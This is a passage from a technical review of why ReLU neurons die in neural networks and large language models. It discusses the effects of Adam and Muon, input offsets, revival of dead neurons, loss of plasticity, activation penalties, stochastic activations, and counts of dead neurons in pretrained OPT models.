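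In this model every neuron eventually dies, but in actual networks the number of dead neurons levels off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute this to networks fitting their training data so well that the gradient shrinks for all neurons. A large language model seldom fits its training text that closely, so its neurons might keep dying for longer.

Adam left many more dead neurons than SGD with momentum. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute this mainly to Adam's settings, which they say Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also emphasized in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. In their explanation, when a neuron's gradients are very small, Adam's running average of squared gradients, r, becomes tiny, so a few noisier gradients then cause huge steps. They expect a larger ε to help because it limits how small the denominator in Adam's update can get.

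But they compared two optimizers and did not vary Adam's settings one at a time, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The size of the effect also depends strongly on how slowly r adapts. In their discussion, they give its decay rate as 0.99 instead of the default 0.999. At 0.99, the first step after the sudden jump in the gradient equals the learning rate, and the largest step is only 2.1 times the learning rate.

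Width also had an effect. Wider versions of ResNet-18 lost a larger share of their neurons, although more neurons remained alive in total.

### Inputs that lie far from zero

Norton tested whether the offset of a layer's inputs also matters after training has begun. The main experiments use agents that learn to play Atari games from the screen. A convolutional encoder with fixed random weights turns each screen into 3,136 numbers, which are the inputs to a layer of 64 ReLU neurons.

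Pong has a bright background, and only about 6% of its pixel values vary much from screen to screen. A random encoder leaves the offset of its input roughly unchanged, so the inputs to the trained layer have a median offset of 27.5 in Pong, compared with 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. Fewer neurons survive in the games with larger offsets, but this is only a correlation, since the games differ in many other ways.

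To change the offset within one game, Norton computed the average Pong screen and subtracted it from every screen before the encoder received it. This reduced the offsets for six encoders from 23–33 to about 0.7. The number of live neurons, defined as those with a positive pre-activation on at least 1% of a set of saved screens, rose from 3–6 of 64 to 59–63. Under another rule, requiring an average output above 0.01, 38–53 neurons were alive after the subtraction.

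Norton also added a fixed vector to the encoder's output while leaving the screens unchanged. When the vector lowered the offset, 56–63 neurons survived, compared with 2 or 3 when it raised the offset. In Breakout, raising the offset reduced the median number of live neurons from 16 to 2 or fewer.

Random initialization should leave about half of the 64 neurons alive on average, so it can't account for all of the dead neurons in Pong. Norton did not measure how many of the agents' neurons died before training and how many died during it, but did measure this in sparse autoencoders trained on activations from GPT-2, a small language model. The table compares the share of dead neurons that the offset formula of Simon and colleagues predicts at initialization with the share that Norton found after training, both for 400,000 tokens.

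| Offset | Predicted dead at initialization | Dead after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in GPT-2 | under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 1.8 | 0.6% | 23% |
| 3.6 | 10% | 84% |
| 7.2 | 26% | 99% |

At the two highest offsets, most of the features that ended up dead had been alive at the start, and most had died by step 50. One would expect this if each step moves all of a feature's pre-activations together. A high learning rate also killed features at GPT-2's own offset. With a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.001, 41% of features were dead after training, but subtracting the mean activation reduced this to 0.5%.

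The autoencoders' training loss penalizes activity, which might have caused some of these deaths. Norton repeated the tests with an adjusted penalty and with no penalty, and the share of dead features still rose overall with the offset. But without a penalty, many features died even at GPT-2's own offset, and Norton could not explain why.

The evidence for the step-size calculation is weaker. In Breakout, the layer with 3,136 inputs per neuron lost 75% of its neurons, while the next layer, with 64 inputs per neuron, lost 27%. The layers also differ in other ways, so the number of inputs may not explain the gap. Norton then divided the learning rate of the larger layer by 49, the ratio of the two input counts. In Pong, this raised the number of live neurons from 3–6 to 34–41. In image classifiers, the learning rate that kept a fixed number of neurons alive was roughly inversely proportional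 to the number of inputs. A similar test in autoencoders failed at first and succeeded only after Norton corrected its design.

All these results come from one independent researcher working with small networks. Most settings had only one run per encoder. Repeated Breakout runs differed by up to 7 live neurons, which is small compared with the change in Pong. Some tests missed the thresholds Norton had set beforehand, including one for the correlation between offset and live neurons in Breakout.

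In the agents, changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs, and larger inputs let each step move the pre-activation further. Only the autoencoder experiments held the size constant. Norton also mentions contrary evidence from a 2024 study by Lyle and coauthors, who found that subtracting the mean did little against dead neurons and that the benefit of layer normalization came from rescaling.

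### How often dead neurons come back

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured revival in ResNet-18 by comparing the set of neurons dead earlier in training with the set dead later. They divided the number of neurons common to both sets by the size of the smaller set. They report an overlap of over 90% in the appendix text, but over 99% for Adam and about 75% for SGD with momentum in the caption of the accompanying figure.

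Under SGD with momentum, most revivals came right after scheduled cuts in the learning rate, and most of the revived neurons soon died again. The paper does not test what caused the revivals, so the timing is only a correlation.

The overlap can also understate revival. If 40 of 100 dead neurons revived and no others died, the smaller set would be the remaining 60, all of which were dead before, so the overlap would be 100%. The number of dead neurons was fairly stable after the early jump, which limits this error but does not remove it.

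Dead neurons seem to revive more often when the inputs to their layer change a lot. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) describes switching a small MLP to a new set of random labels. The number of dead neurons jumped right after the switch, and then some of them became active again.

Norton found a larger recovery when the encoder was trained together with the rest of the agent. In Pong, the number of live neurons first fell to 16–23 of 64, then rose to 63 or 64 by the end of training. Meanwhile, training lowered the offset of the encoder's output from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4. With the same encoders frozen, only 3–6 neurons were alive at the end. Training the encoder clearly helped, but Norton did not test whether the lower offset revived the neurons. Some of them may not have been strictly dead, since a neuron can be occasionally active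 and still count as dead under the 1% rule.

A neuron that is on for only a few inputs still gets a gradient, but it learns slowly. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) analyzes a single ReLU neuron that learns a linear target from normally distributed inputs by plain gradient descent, one example at a time. Close to the solution, each step multiplies the neuron's average error by 1 − ηp in all but three directions of its parameter space, where η is the learning rate and p is the share of inputs that turn the neuron on.

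With a learning rate of η = 0.01, halving the error takes about 140 steps if the neuron is on half the time and about 1,400 if it is on 5% of the time. A neuron active on only 0.001% of tokens, like the least active one in T5's first layer, would need about 7 million steps. A higher learning rate generally can't make up for this, because it would make the remaining directions unstable.

Douglas and Yu also measured how often neurons were on in four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In layers without skip connections, neurons were on less than half the time by the end of training, and layers with low activity generally took longer to settle. These measurements fit the theory but are only correlational. The theory describes slow learning in rarely active neurons, so it doesn't explain how a neuron dies. In a short experiment, though, a neuron that is almost never on would be hard to tell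 from a dead one.

### Dead neurons and the ability to keep learning

Much of the interest in dead neurons comes from the idea that they reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data. A network made up mostly of dead neurons can hardly learn, but Lyle and colleagues found that networks often lose plasticity without any neurons getting stuck in the flat part of their activation function. They connect this to changes in the loss function's curvature, or how sharply it bends around the current weights.

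Lyle and colleagues also tested whether the number of dead neurons, the size of the weights or the number of independent directions in a layer's activations could explain lost plasticity, with largely negative results. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) cites this work and a study by Gulcehre and coauthors as showing that many of the proposed mechanisms are insufficient.

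*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), by contrast, concludes that dead neurons are one cause of lost plasticity. Networks trained on one task after another with ordinary backpropagation accumulated dead neurons as their performance fell, and methods that kept neurons from dying greatly reduced the loss of plasticity. But the networks lost other useful features of their initial weights at the same time, including small weights and diversity among neurons, so methods that protect neurons may also help by preserving those features. The two sets of findings are compatible if dead neurons sometimes contribute to lost plasticity but are not necessary for it.

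Norton's experiments also show that keeping more neurons alive does not always help. In Pong, subtracting the average screen let agents with a frozen encoder reach a score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none reached it in 50 million steps on the original screens. In Breakout, subtracting the average screen kept more neurons alive but did not clearly improve average scores. Reducing the learning rate of the first trained layer in Breakout raised the number of live neurons from 9–26 to 36–46, but those agents scored lower, possibly because the layer learned too slowly. In image classifiers, a higher offset cut the median number of live neurons from 58 to 19 of 64, while accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.4%.

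## Experiments that train language models with ReLU neurons

In two studies that tracked language models through training, the number of unused neurons leveled off early, as it did in small networks. How many neurons die depends heavily on the layer, the training settings and whether the loss penalizes neuron activity.

### Deaths under the ordinary training loss

Wild and Anderson trained a transformer with six MLP layers of 32,768 ReLU neurons each to predict the next token of web text. The loss had no penalty on activity. They counted how many neurons in each layer were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

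| Layer | Active in the first batch | Switched off during training | Switched on during training | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% | 95.6% |

About 30% of all neurons were silent at the end of training, and almost half of these were in the first layer. Before training, only 3% to 12.5% were silent, far below the 50% limit from initialization theory. Simon and colleagues' offset formula would give the two ends of this range at offsets of about 2 and 3.2, but Wild and Anderson did not measure the offset.

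Nearly all the neurons in the last layer that were silent at the start became active, while almost none in the first layer did. This would be expected if changing inputs revive neurons, because the last layer has more trainable layers before it. Wild and Anderson also consider the explanation that later layers learn features that benefit from more neurons.

Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps. The number of silent neurons then rose steeply and was roughly stable by step 50,000 of a million. Wild and Anderson identified the neurons that were silent in one batch at step 50,000 and held them at zero for the rest of training. They found no statistical difference in accuracy.

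They argue from this timing that neurons don't die by accident. If large, unlucky steps were to blame, most deaths should have come in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest. This argument is weak. The learning rate rose for 5,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If that curve spans the full million steps, the learning rate at step 50,000 was still above 99% of its peak, so the neurons died while it was close to its highest.

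Varying the learning rate gave mixed results. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 cut the share of active neurons from 37% to 13% in the first layer and from 77% to 70% overall, in line with the small-network experiments. But the share in the third layer rose from 56% to 71%, and raising the peak further to 0.005 left the overall share at 70%.

Wild and Anderson tested whether the unused neurons were simply more than the model needed. They trained a second model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the same layer had used in an earlier run, which shrank the first layer from 32,768 neurons to 7,455. If the removed neurons had been unnecessary, the smaller model should have used nearly all of its own, but its first layer used only 1,364 of 7,455, or 18%, compared with 23% in the earlier run. The share of neurons used changed by less than five percentage points in every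 layer, and the smaller model performed substantially worse.

A model can therefore leave neurons unused even when it would benefit from more live ones. This suggests that the cause is training dynamics rather than lack of need, though it doesn't show that the unused neurons could have become useful. The share of neurons active also varied between runs. In the first layer, it ended at 13% in the main run and 23% in the run used for this test, which Wild and Anderson describe as having the standard settings.

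### Why activity falls without a penalty

Li and colleagues described the broader decline in activity behind these deaths. About half of the neurons in T5-Base are active on a given token at initialization. By the end of training, the average across layers is 2.7%, although nothing in the loss rewards inactivity.

They first tested whether the data cause the sparsity. They trained image transformers on real images with random labels, on images made of random pixels, and on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the network never saw the same example twice. With random labels or random pixels, fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active. With endless random data, 10% to 20% were active in the middle layers. These figures are all far below the initial 50%, so neither meaningful data nor memorization is necessary for sparsity.

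Li and colleagues then proved that the first gradient step tends to lower the pre-activations of active neurons. Take a final layer with output y = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, a target t and the loss ½‖y − t‖². The derivative of the loss with respect to the activation of neuron i is

vᵢ · (y − t) = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (sum of aⱼ vᵢ · vⱼ over the other neurons) − vᵢ · t.

At initialization, the output weights are random with mean zero, and unrelated to each other and to the target. The last two terms therefore average to zero, leaving aᵢ‖vᵢ‖². This is positive for every active neuron, so gradient descent lowers the pre-activations of active neurons on average, and it does not raise those of inactive neurons to compensate. An active neuron initially adds a random vector to the output, which increases the error on average.

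The proof also covers the cross-entropy loss that language models use, but it applies only to the last layer and the first training step. After that step, the output weights depend on the targets. In BERT, another language model, Li and colleagues saw pre-activations start centered on zero and quickly shift below it.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, look for an explanation that holds for deep networks and long training. Standard training favors flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Peng and colleagues derive an equality for ReLU layers:

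share of active neurons = flatness measure ÷ (squared length of the layer's inputs × squared gradient on its activations).

A lower flatness measure means a flatter minimum. Their measure is a weighted sum over several losses, but a simplified version conveys the idea. On one input x, the gradient on a neuron's input weights is g x if the neuron is on, where g is the gradient on its activation, and zero if it is off. If g² is the same for all neurons, the squared gradients of the layer add up to

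(number of active neurons) × g² × ‖x‖².

Dividing by g²‖x‖² gives the number of active neurons. Squared gradients are closely related to the curvature of a cross-entropy loss, and therefore to its flatness.

Such an equality holds whatever causes the sparsity. In their measurements, activity fell because the denominator grew faster than the flatness measure, so the layers could become sparser without the minima becoming flatter. They found more direct support by making three changes designed to lower the ratio: stronger gradient noise, a minimum value for the scales in layer normalization, and a new activation function. Together, these changes improved sparsity at inference by at least 36% in relative terms on both image and text data.

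Both explanations concern average activity, which can be low without any neurons being dead. T5-Base's first layer had no dead neurons on 409,600 tokens, although 93.5% of its neurons were active on less than 10% of tokens. 99% were active on more than 1%. A neuron active on a random 1% of tokens would almost certainly activate at least once in 8,192 tokens, so Wild and Anderson's smaller sample can't explain why they found most of their first layer unused. Their layers were more than ten times as wide, and they found that wider models use a smaller share of their neurons. The two models also differ in architecture and optimizer, so width may be only part of the reason.

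### Adding a penalty on activations

Sparse activations can save computation, so some developers add a penalty during training to increase sparsity. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters with such a penalty in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*.

These models have gated MLP layers, as most recent language models do. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, one that computes the gate's pre-activation z and one that computes a value u. The neuron outputs h = ReLU(z) · u. If z is negative on every input, the neuron is dead and all of its weights get zero gradient, as in an ungated layer.

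The L1 penalty is the average of |h| over all tokens, neurons and layers, multiplied by a coefficient. While the gate is on, the derivative of |h| with respect to z is |u|, which is never negative. The penalty can therefore only push the gate down, while the ordinary loss can push it either way. Once the gate is off on every input, neither the penalty nor the loss has a gradient through it.

Cetin and colleagues tried eight penalty coefficients, from 0 to 0.0001, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 5,632 neurons per layer. Without a penalty, an average of 911 neurons per layer were active for each token. They describe this as "more than 20% sparsity", but 911 is 16% of 5,632, so the layers were 84% sparse. At the highest coefficient, less than one neuron per layer was active on average, though a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred.

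They recommend a penalty coefficient of 0.00002. The table compares this setting with two unpenalized models and two attempts to prevent neuron death. SiLU is a smooth activation function, z / (1 + e^(−z)), that rarely outputs exactly zero.

| 1.5B model | Coefficient | Active neurons per token | Cross-entropy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0 | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
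| ReLU with penalty | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| ReLU with penalty and resets | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| ReLU with delayed penalty | 0.0003 | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it is never active during a training step of about a million tokens. If activations occur at random, a neuron inactive for that long is very probably active on fewer than one token in 350,000. At the recommended penalty coefficient, more than 30% of neurons were dead by this definition, and the share was higher with stronger penalties. Both sparsity and the number of dead neurons stabilized after about 1,000 steps, or a billion tokens.

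They call these neurons permanently inactive, but the share of dead neurons at each step can't establish that, since different neurons could be silent at different steps.

At the recommended setting, accuracy on seven reasoning tasks fell by only 0.2 percentage points, about the size of a gap between gated and ungated models that Cetin and colleagues attribute to random variation. Differences at the other three model sizes ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.1. But cross-entropy, which measures the model's error in predicting text, rose by 0.042, nearly three times the gap between the unpenalized ReLU and SiLU models. At a coefficient of 0.00003, which Cetin and colleagues still treat as safe in the main text, task accuracy dropped from 46.4% to 44.8%, according to the appendix.

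### Preventing the deaths that the penalty causes

For the resets in the table, Cetin and colleagues replaced each dead neuron's gate weights after every training step with a mix of 90% old weights and 10% fresh random noise. If a neuron stayed dead for 22 steps, the contribution of its original gate weights would shrink to about a tenth, while the resets would leave its other input weights and its output weights unchanged. In the delayed run, they instead trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty and then gradually raised the penalty coefficient over the next 5,000.

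Both methods prevented almost all neuron deaths, but neither improved the model much. With resets, the cross-entropy was 2.298, compared with 2.297 when more than 30% of neurons were dead. Task accuracy rose by 0.4 points, a small gain that needs repeated runs to confirm. The penalized model's higher cross-entropy therefore probably comes from the limit on activity, not from the dead neurons. This is also evidence against the capacity interpretation, at least for models this small, because the network gained many live neurons but predicted text no better. However, the penalty may have kept the network from using the extra neurons, since the number active per token stayed at 29.

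The delayed run is harder to interpret because its final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one. Even so, 108 neurons were active per token, and this number kept growing during training. Cetin and colleagues report that raising the coefficient further made training unstable.

### Training with a smoother activation function first

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, tried to avoid dead neurons by changing the activation function instead. They trained gated models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters without a penalty on activity and compared ReLU and SiLU separately for negative and positive pre-activations. The table gives the loss on text not used for training.

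| Function below zero | Function above zero | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| ReLU | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |

Replacing only ReLU's negative side closes more than 90% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU. ReLU's disadvantage therefore comes almost entirely from its negative side, where the function is flat and neurons get no gradient. But SiLU also gives a non-zero output for negative inputs, so the missing gradient may not be the whole reason.

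In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lomeli and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if the length of its gate weight vector was less than a thousandth of the average in its layer. After ordinary ReLU training, a large fraction of neurons met this condition. Strictly, these neurons are near-dead, because a very short weight vector can still produce tiny positive values.

Training with SiLU and switching to ReLU for the last 5% of steps eliminated the near-zero vectors, and about 80% of activations were still zero. But the model was no better than one trained with ReLU throughout. Improving on it required combining the switch with stochastic activations. With these, during most of training, each negative pre-activation passes through SiLU with some probability, such as 30%, and otherwise becomes zero. After the final switch to ReLU, this combination lowered the loss to 2.138 for the smaller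 model and 1.992 for the larger one.

Lomeli and colleagues attribute the improvement over ordinary ReLU training to the disappearance of dead neurons. Their own comparison weakens this explanation, since switching from SiLU to ReLU also removed the dead neurons but brought no improvement. *Stochastic activations* and the reset experiment both show that a model can be free of dead neurons and still perform no better.

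Another proposal, *N-ReLU* (2025), replaces ReLU's zero output with random noise. It reports no dead neurons in small classifiers of handwritten digits, but a neuron that outputs noise can't be classified as dead based on its output.

Dead neurons show up in the weights, as Lomeli and colleagues assume, only if weight decay has acted on them for long enough. With Lomeli and colleagues' decay strength of 0.1 and about 47,000 steps, decay alone would shrink the weights of a neuron that was dead from the start to about 0.1% of their original size at the higher of their two peak learning rates (0.003), but only to about 15% at the lower one (0.0008). The same calculation leaves about 20% in Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, so searching that model for near-zero gate vectors could miss most of its dead neurons.

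### Deaths with and without a penalty

In Cetin and colleagues' delayed run, the first 5,000 steps used only the ordinary loss, and almost no dead neurons appeared. In the standard run, which applied the penalty from the start, deaths had leveled off by step 1,000. The penalty therefore caused most of the deaths in these models.

The penalty also killed far fewer neurons when it was introduced later, even with a much higher coefficient. By step 5,000, many neurons may have become useful enough for the ordinary loss to keep them active despite the penalty, but Cetin and colleagues did not test this.

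Training on the ordinary loss alone can also kill many neurons. In Wild and Anderson's model, most of these deaths occurred between steps 8,000 and 50,000, well after the step by which deaths caused by the penalty had leveled off in the Sakana AI and NVIDIA models. This comparison is rough because the models differ and a step may cover a different amount of text in each study. Lomeli and colleagues did not report when their neurons died.

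It is less clear why so many neurons died under the ordinary loss in Lomeli and colleagues' model and apparently so few in Cetin and colleagues'. Both are gated ReLU models with 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and the same weight decay. Without a penalty, 5% of neurons were active on an average token in Lomeli and colleagues' model and 16% in Cetin and colleagues'. Lomeli and colleagues' layers were wider, with 8,960 neurons instead of 5,632, and their peak learning rate was three times as high if the larger of the two rates they report is correct. Experiments on small networks linked greater width and higher learning rates to more dead neurons, but nobody has varied these settings one at a time in the two models.

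## Counts of dead neurons in pretrained OPT models

The best-known count of dead neurons in pretrained language models is for OPT, which Meta AI released in 2022 in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues examined the eight sizes up to 66 billion in a 2023 paper, published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2024. All OPT models use ReLU, so the count needs no threshold.

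### The method and the text sample

Voita and colleagues ran text through each model and recorded which neurons had a non-zero activation. This takes only forward passes, so they could load one layer at a time onto a single GPU, even for the 66B model. They used over 20 million tokens to find dead neurons (a later section discusses whether that is enough). The text came from Wikipedia, HackerNews, Reddit, Stack Exchange, mathematics problems, program code, European Parliament proceedings, legal documents and PubMed abstracts.

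Some of these sources were not in OPT's training data. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, list the parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, that they used for training, and the parliamentary, legal, medical and Stack Exchange parts are not among them. The dead neurons did not activate on text from these sources either, which is evidence against the simplest version of the capacity reading, in which any new domain would activate many of them. But the training data also included web pages, some of which surely dealt with law and medicine.

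### What 70% of a layer amounts to

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons were dead on the whole sample. Zhang and colleagues report that this model has 64 layers and a residual stream of 9,216 entries. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, which would be 36,864 here. That figure is consistent with the highest neuron number among the examples that Voita and colleagues print, which is 35,511. It also brings the total of attention and MLP weights to 65.2 billion, close to the model's stated size.

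Each neuron has 9,216 input weights and 9,216 output weights, or 18,432 in total. A layer with 70% of its neurons dead has about 25,800 dead neurons. Together they have 476 million weights, more than the entire 350M model. None of these weights affected the output on any of the 20 million tokens.

Voita and colleagues found dead neurons only in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live neurons also fired most rarely. Larger models had a higher share of dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. The 350M model was the only exception.

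Zhang and colleagues drew OPT's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and set all biases to zero, so the theoretical limit of 50% dead neurons at initialization applies. In a layer that ends up 70% dead, at least about 7,400 neurons must therefore have died during training.

### A neuron for each pattern

Voita and colleagues suggest that the cause is the ratio of concepts to neurons. In their view, early layers mostly represent shallow, discrete features, such as particular words. There are few enough of these that many can have their own neuron, which is inactive unless its feature occurs. A larger model has more neurons, so more features can have their own. Later layers represent finer distinctions in meaning, which are far too numerous for each to have its own neuron.

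Their main evidence is a group of neurons they call token detectors, which fire if and only if the current token is one of a small set. To qualify, a neuron must meet two conditions:

- One to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
- It fires at least 95% of the times that those tokens occur.

The counts exclude activations on the marker at the start of each text, because many neurons activate mostly on this marker. A neuron that fires only on the marker would be alive by the strict definition, though it never responds to the text itself.

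The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors. One fires on "title", "titles" and "Title", another on "weather" with and without a capital letter. No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detect over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't. The output weights of the "weather" neuron promote likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" and suppress "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, which removes information about the current token from the residual stream.

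Token detectors show that early neurons can specialize, and larger models have more of these detectors. This helps explain why live neurons in the early layers fire so rarely, but it is weaker evidence about the dead ones. Even if all 5,351 detectors in the 66B model were in its first half, they would make up less than 0.5% of the 1.18 million neurons there. A single layer with 70% of its neurons dead has almost five times as many dead neurons as the whole model has token detectors.

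The account also doesn't explain why neurons would go unused when there are still patterns to detect. The detected tokens are only about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary of roughly 50,000, and text contains many more common two- and three-token sequences than that. Voita and colleagues did find neurons that detect three-token sequences, and the number of sequences detected jumped at 30B, so neurons in larger models do detect longer patterns. Something must have prevented the silent neurons from doing the same.

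Voita and colleagues say their account would gain support if the silent neurons responded to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. They also consider the account compatible with completely dead neurons, so the count of dead neurons can't confirm or refute it.

### Neurons that respond to position

While studying dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that never fire except at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text is about. They then searched for neurons whose activity depends on position, using the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is on:

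I = (1/T) × sum over positions p of [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ].

Here T is the text length (2,048 tokens), f_p is how often the neuron is on at position p, and f is how often it is on overall. If position makes no difference, every f_p equals f and I is zero. A neuron that is always on in the first half of a text and always off in the second has I = log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues call a neuron positional if I is above 0.05.

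In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text, offset from one another so that together they cover every position. The larger models have no oscillating neurons and seem to encode absolute position less precisely. In a 125M model that Voita and colleagues trained themselves, oscillating neurons were present after 300,000 batches but not after 150,000, so some neurons take on their final role late in training.

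A count of dead neurons depends on the length of the texts as well as their number, because a neuron that activates only after position 1,000 will look dead on any collection of shorter texts. The 0.05 threshold for mutual information can also miss the neurons that prompted the search, because a neuron that is active only at the first ten positions, and at all of them, scores about 0.03.

### Early death, spare width and optimizer settings

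Another possible explanation is that neurons die early in training and stay dead, as they did in Wild and Anderson's small transformers. If OPT's neurons died on a similar schedule, most of the dead ones would be left over from early training, regardless of which patterns the finished layers represent.

A count of dead neurons made after training can't distinguish neurons that died in the first thousand steps from those that had a function for most of training and then lost it. Counts at several points in training would separate the two. Voita and colleagues had 125M-parameter models from three points in training, but they report only the positional neurons in them.

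The final weights might still show roughly when a neuron died. A neuron that died almost immediately should have input weights close to their random initial values, shrunk by weight decay. With the 66B model's settings and a full schedule of 300 billion tokens, decay alone would leave the weights at about half their original size. Dead neurons with weights like this probably died early. Clear structure in the weights would suggest that the neuron died later.

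The trend with scale also has several possible causes, because Zhang and colleagues changed many settings along with model size. The widths in the table are again based on an assumed four neurons per residual stream entry.

| Model | Layers | Inputs per neuron | Neurons per layer | Peak learning rate | Inputs × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 0.0006 | 0.46 |
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.0003 | 0.31 |
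| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 0.0002 | 0.41 |
| 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 0.00016 | 0.41 |
| 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.00012 | 0.49 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 20,480 | 0.0001 | 0.51 |
| 30B | 48 | 7,168 | 28,672 | 0.0001 | 0.72 |
| 66B | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 0.00008 | 0.74 |

Width is an obvious possible cause, since the layers of the 66B model are twelve times as wide as those of the 125M model. Wild and Anderson compared widths of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 and found that wider models used a smaller share of their neurons. However, their test with narrower layers suggests that the unused neurons were not simply surplus. Depth is a less likely cause, because among their models with 6, 10 and 14 layers, the deeper ones tended to use a larger share of their neurons.

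Higher learning rates generally killed more neurons in small networks, and OPT's peak rate falls as the models grow, so based on the learning rate alone, larger models would have fewer dead neurons, which is the opposite of the observed trend. Norton's argument about weight changes that add up leads to a different prediction, because neurons in larger models have more inputs. The last column of the table shows the number of inputs times the learning rate, which is how far one step of aligned weight changes would lower the pre-activation if all inputs had size 1. This product is lowest for the 350M model, which has no dead neurons, and highest for the 66B model.

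This match may be a coincidence. The 125M model has a higher product than the 1.3B and 2.7B models, which doesn't fit the trend. Pre-activations also start out more spread out in larger models, and the largest possible step shrinks relative to that initial spread, from 2.8 at 125M to 1.3 at 66B. It is unclear which comparison matters more for neuron death.

Sudden jumps in the gradient are probably less dangerous in OPT than in networks trained with Adam's default settings. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and set the decay rate for the average of squared gradients to 0.95 instead of the default 0.999. With this setting, the largest step after such a jump is about 1.1 times the learning rate, instead of 6.6 times.

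Dewulf and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the optimizer matters. They studied Muon, a newer optimizer that treats the input weights of a layer as one matrix, with a row for each neuron. Muon decomposes the running average of the gradient as M = UΣVᵀ and uses UVᵀ as the update. This update is equally strong in every direction, but not for every neuron. If row i of M has length at most ε, the same row of the update has length at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value in Σ. A neuron with small gradients can therefore keep getting small updates while other neurons in the layer learn.

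In experiments with the Muon optimizer, a separate group of neurons received almost no updates. Rescaling every row of the update to the same length eliminated this group and lowered the validation loss. This mechanism doesn't explain OPT's dead neurons, because OPT was trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. But changing only the optimizer changed the number of neurons that received almost no updates, so the training text and the model's width can't be the only things that determine how many neurons go unused.

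### The 350M model without dead neurons

Voita and colleagues found that OPT-350M, unlike the other OPT models they studied, has no dead neurons and no neurons that specialize in a few tokens or token sequences. It does have positional neurons.

They connect this to a difference in how the models apply layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The 350M model normalizes after each attention and MLP block, and the other models normalize before. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) notes the same difference in the published 350M checkpoint. For an MLP block, the two designs are

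- before: x + MLP(LN(x))
- after: LN(x + MLP(x)).

The MLP gets normalized inputs in both cases, because in the second design x comes straight from the normalization after the attention block. But the residual stream differs. If normalization comes first, the stream adds up the updates of all earlier blocks without rescaling them, whereas if it comes last, every block rescales the whole stream. A component that all tokens share could therefore build up differently in the two designs and give the MLP layers different offsets, and Norton's experiments link large offsets to neuron death. The placement also affects the size of the gradients in early layers. Either effect could be the reason, but Voita and colleagues did not measure them.

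The 350M exception is hard to explain by training text or model size alone. Zhang and colleagues describe one training corpus for the whole family, and the 350M model lies between the 125M and 1.3B models in size and width. If a small number of shallow patterns were enough to leave neurons silent, the 350M model should have silent neurons too. Voita and colleagues could reply that its normalization makes it handle those patterns differently, but then the architecture is part of the explanation.

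Still, this is a single model from a single training run, and its other differences from the rest of the family could be responsible. For example, its product of inputs and learning rate is the lowest in the table. Normalizing before each block also can't be sufficient to cause dead neurons, because T5 does this too, and Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first encoder layer of T5-Base.

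A direct test would be to train pairs of models that differ only in where they normalize, using several random seeds. *Quantizable Transformers* describes training models of OPT-125M's size on a single GPU, though all of them normalized before the attention block. If models that normalize last had no dead neurons with any seed while their counterparts did, the placement of normalization would be the cause at that size.

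### Later counts in OPT and other ReLU models

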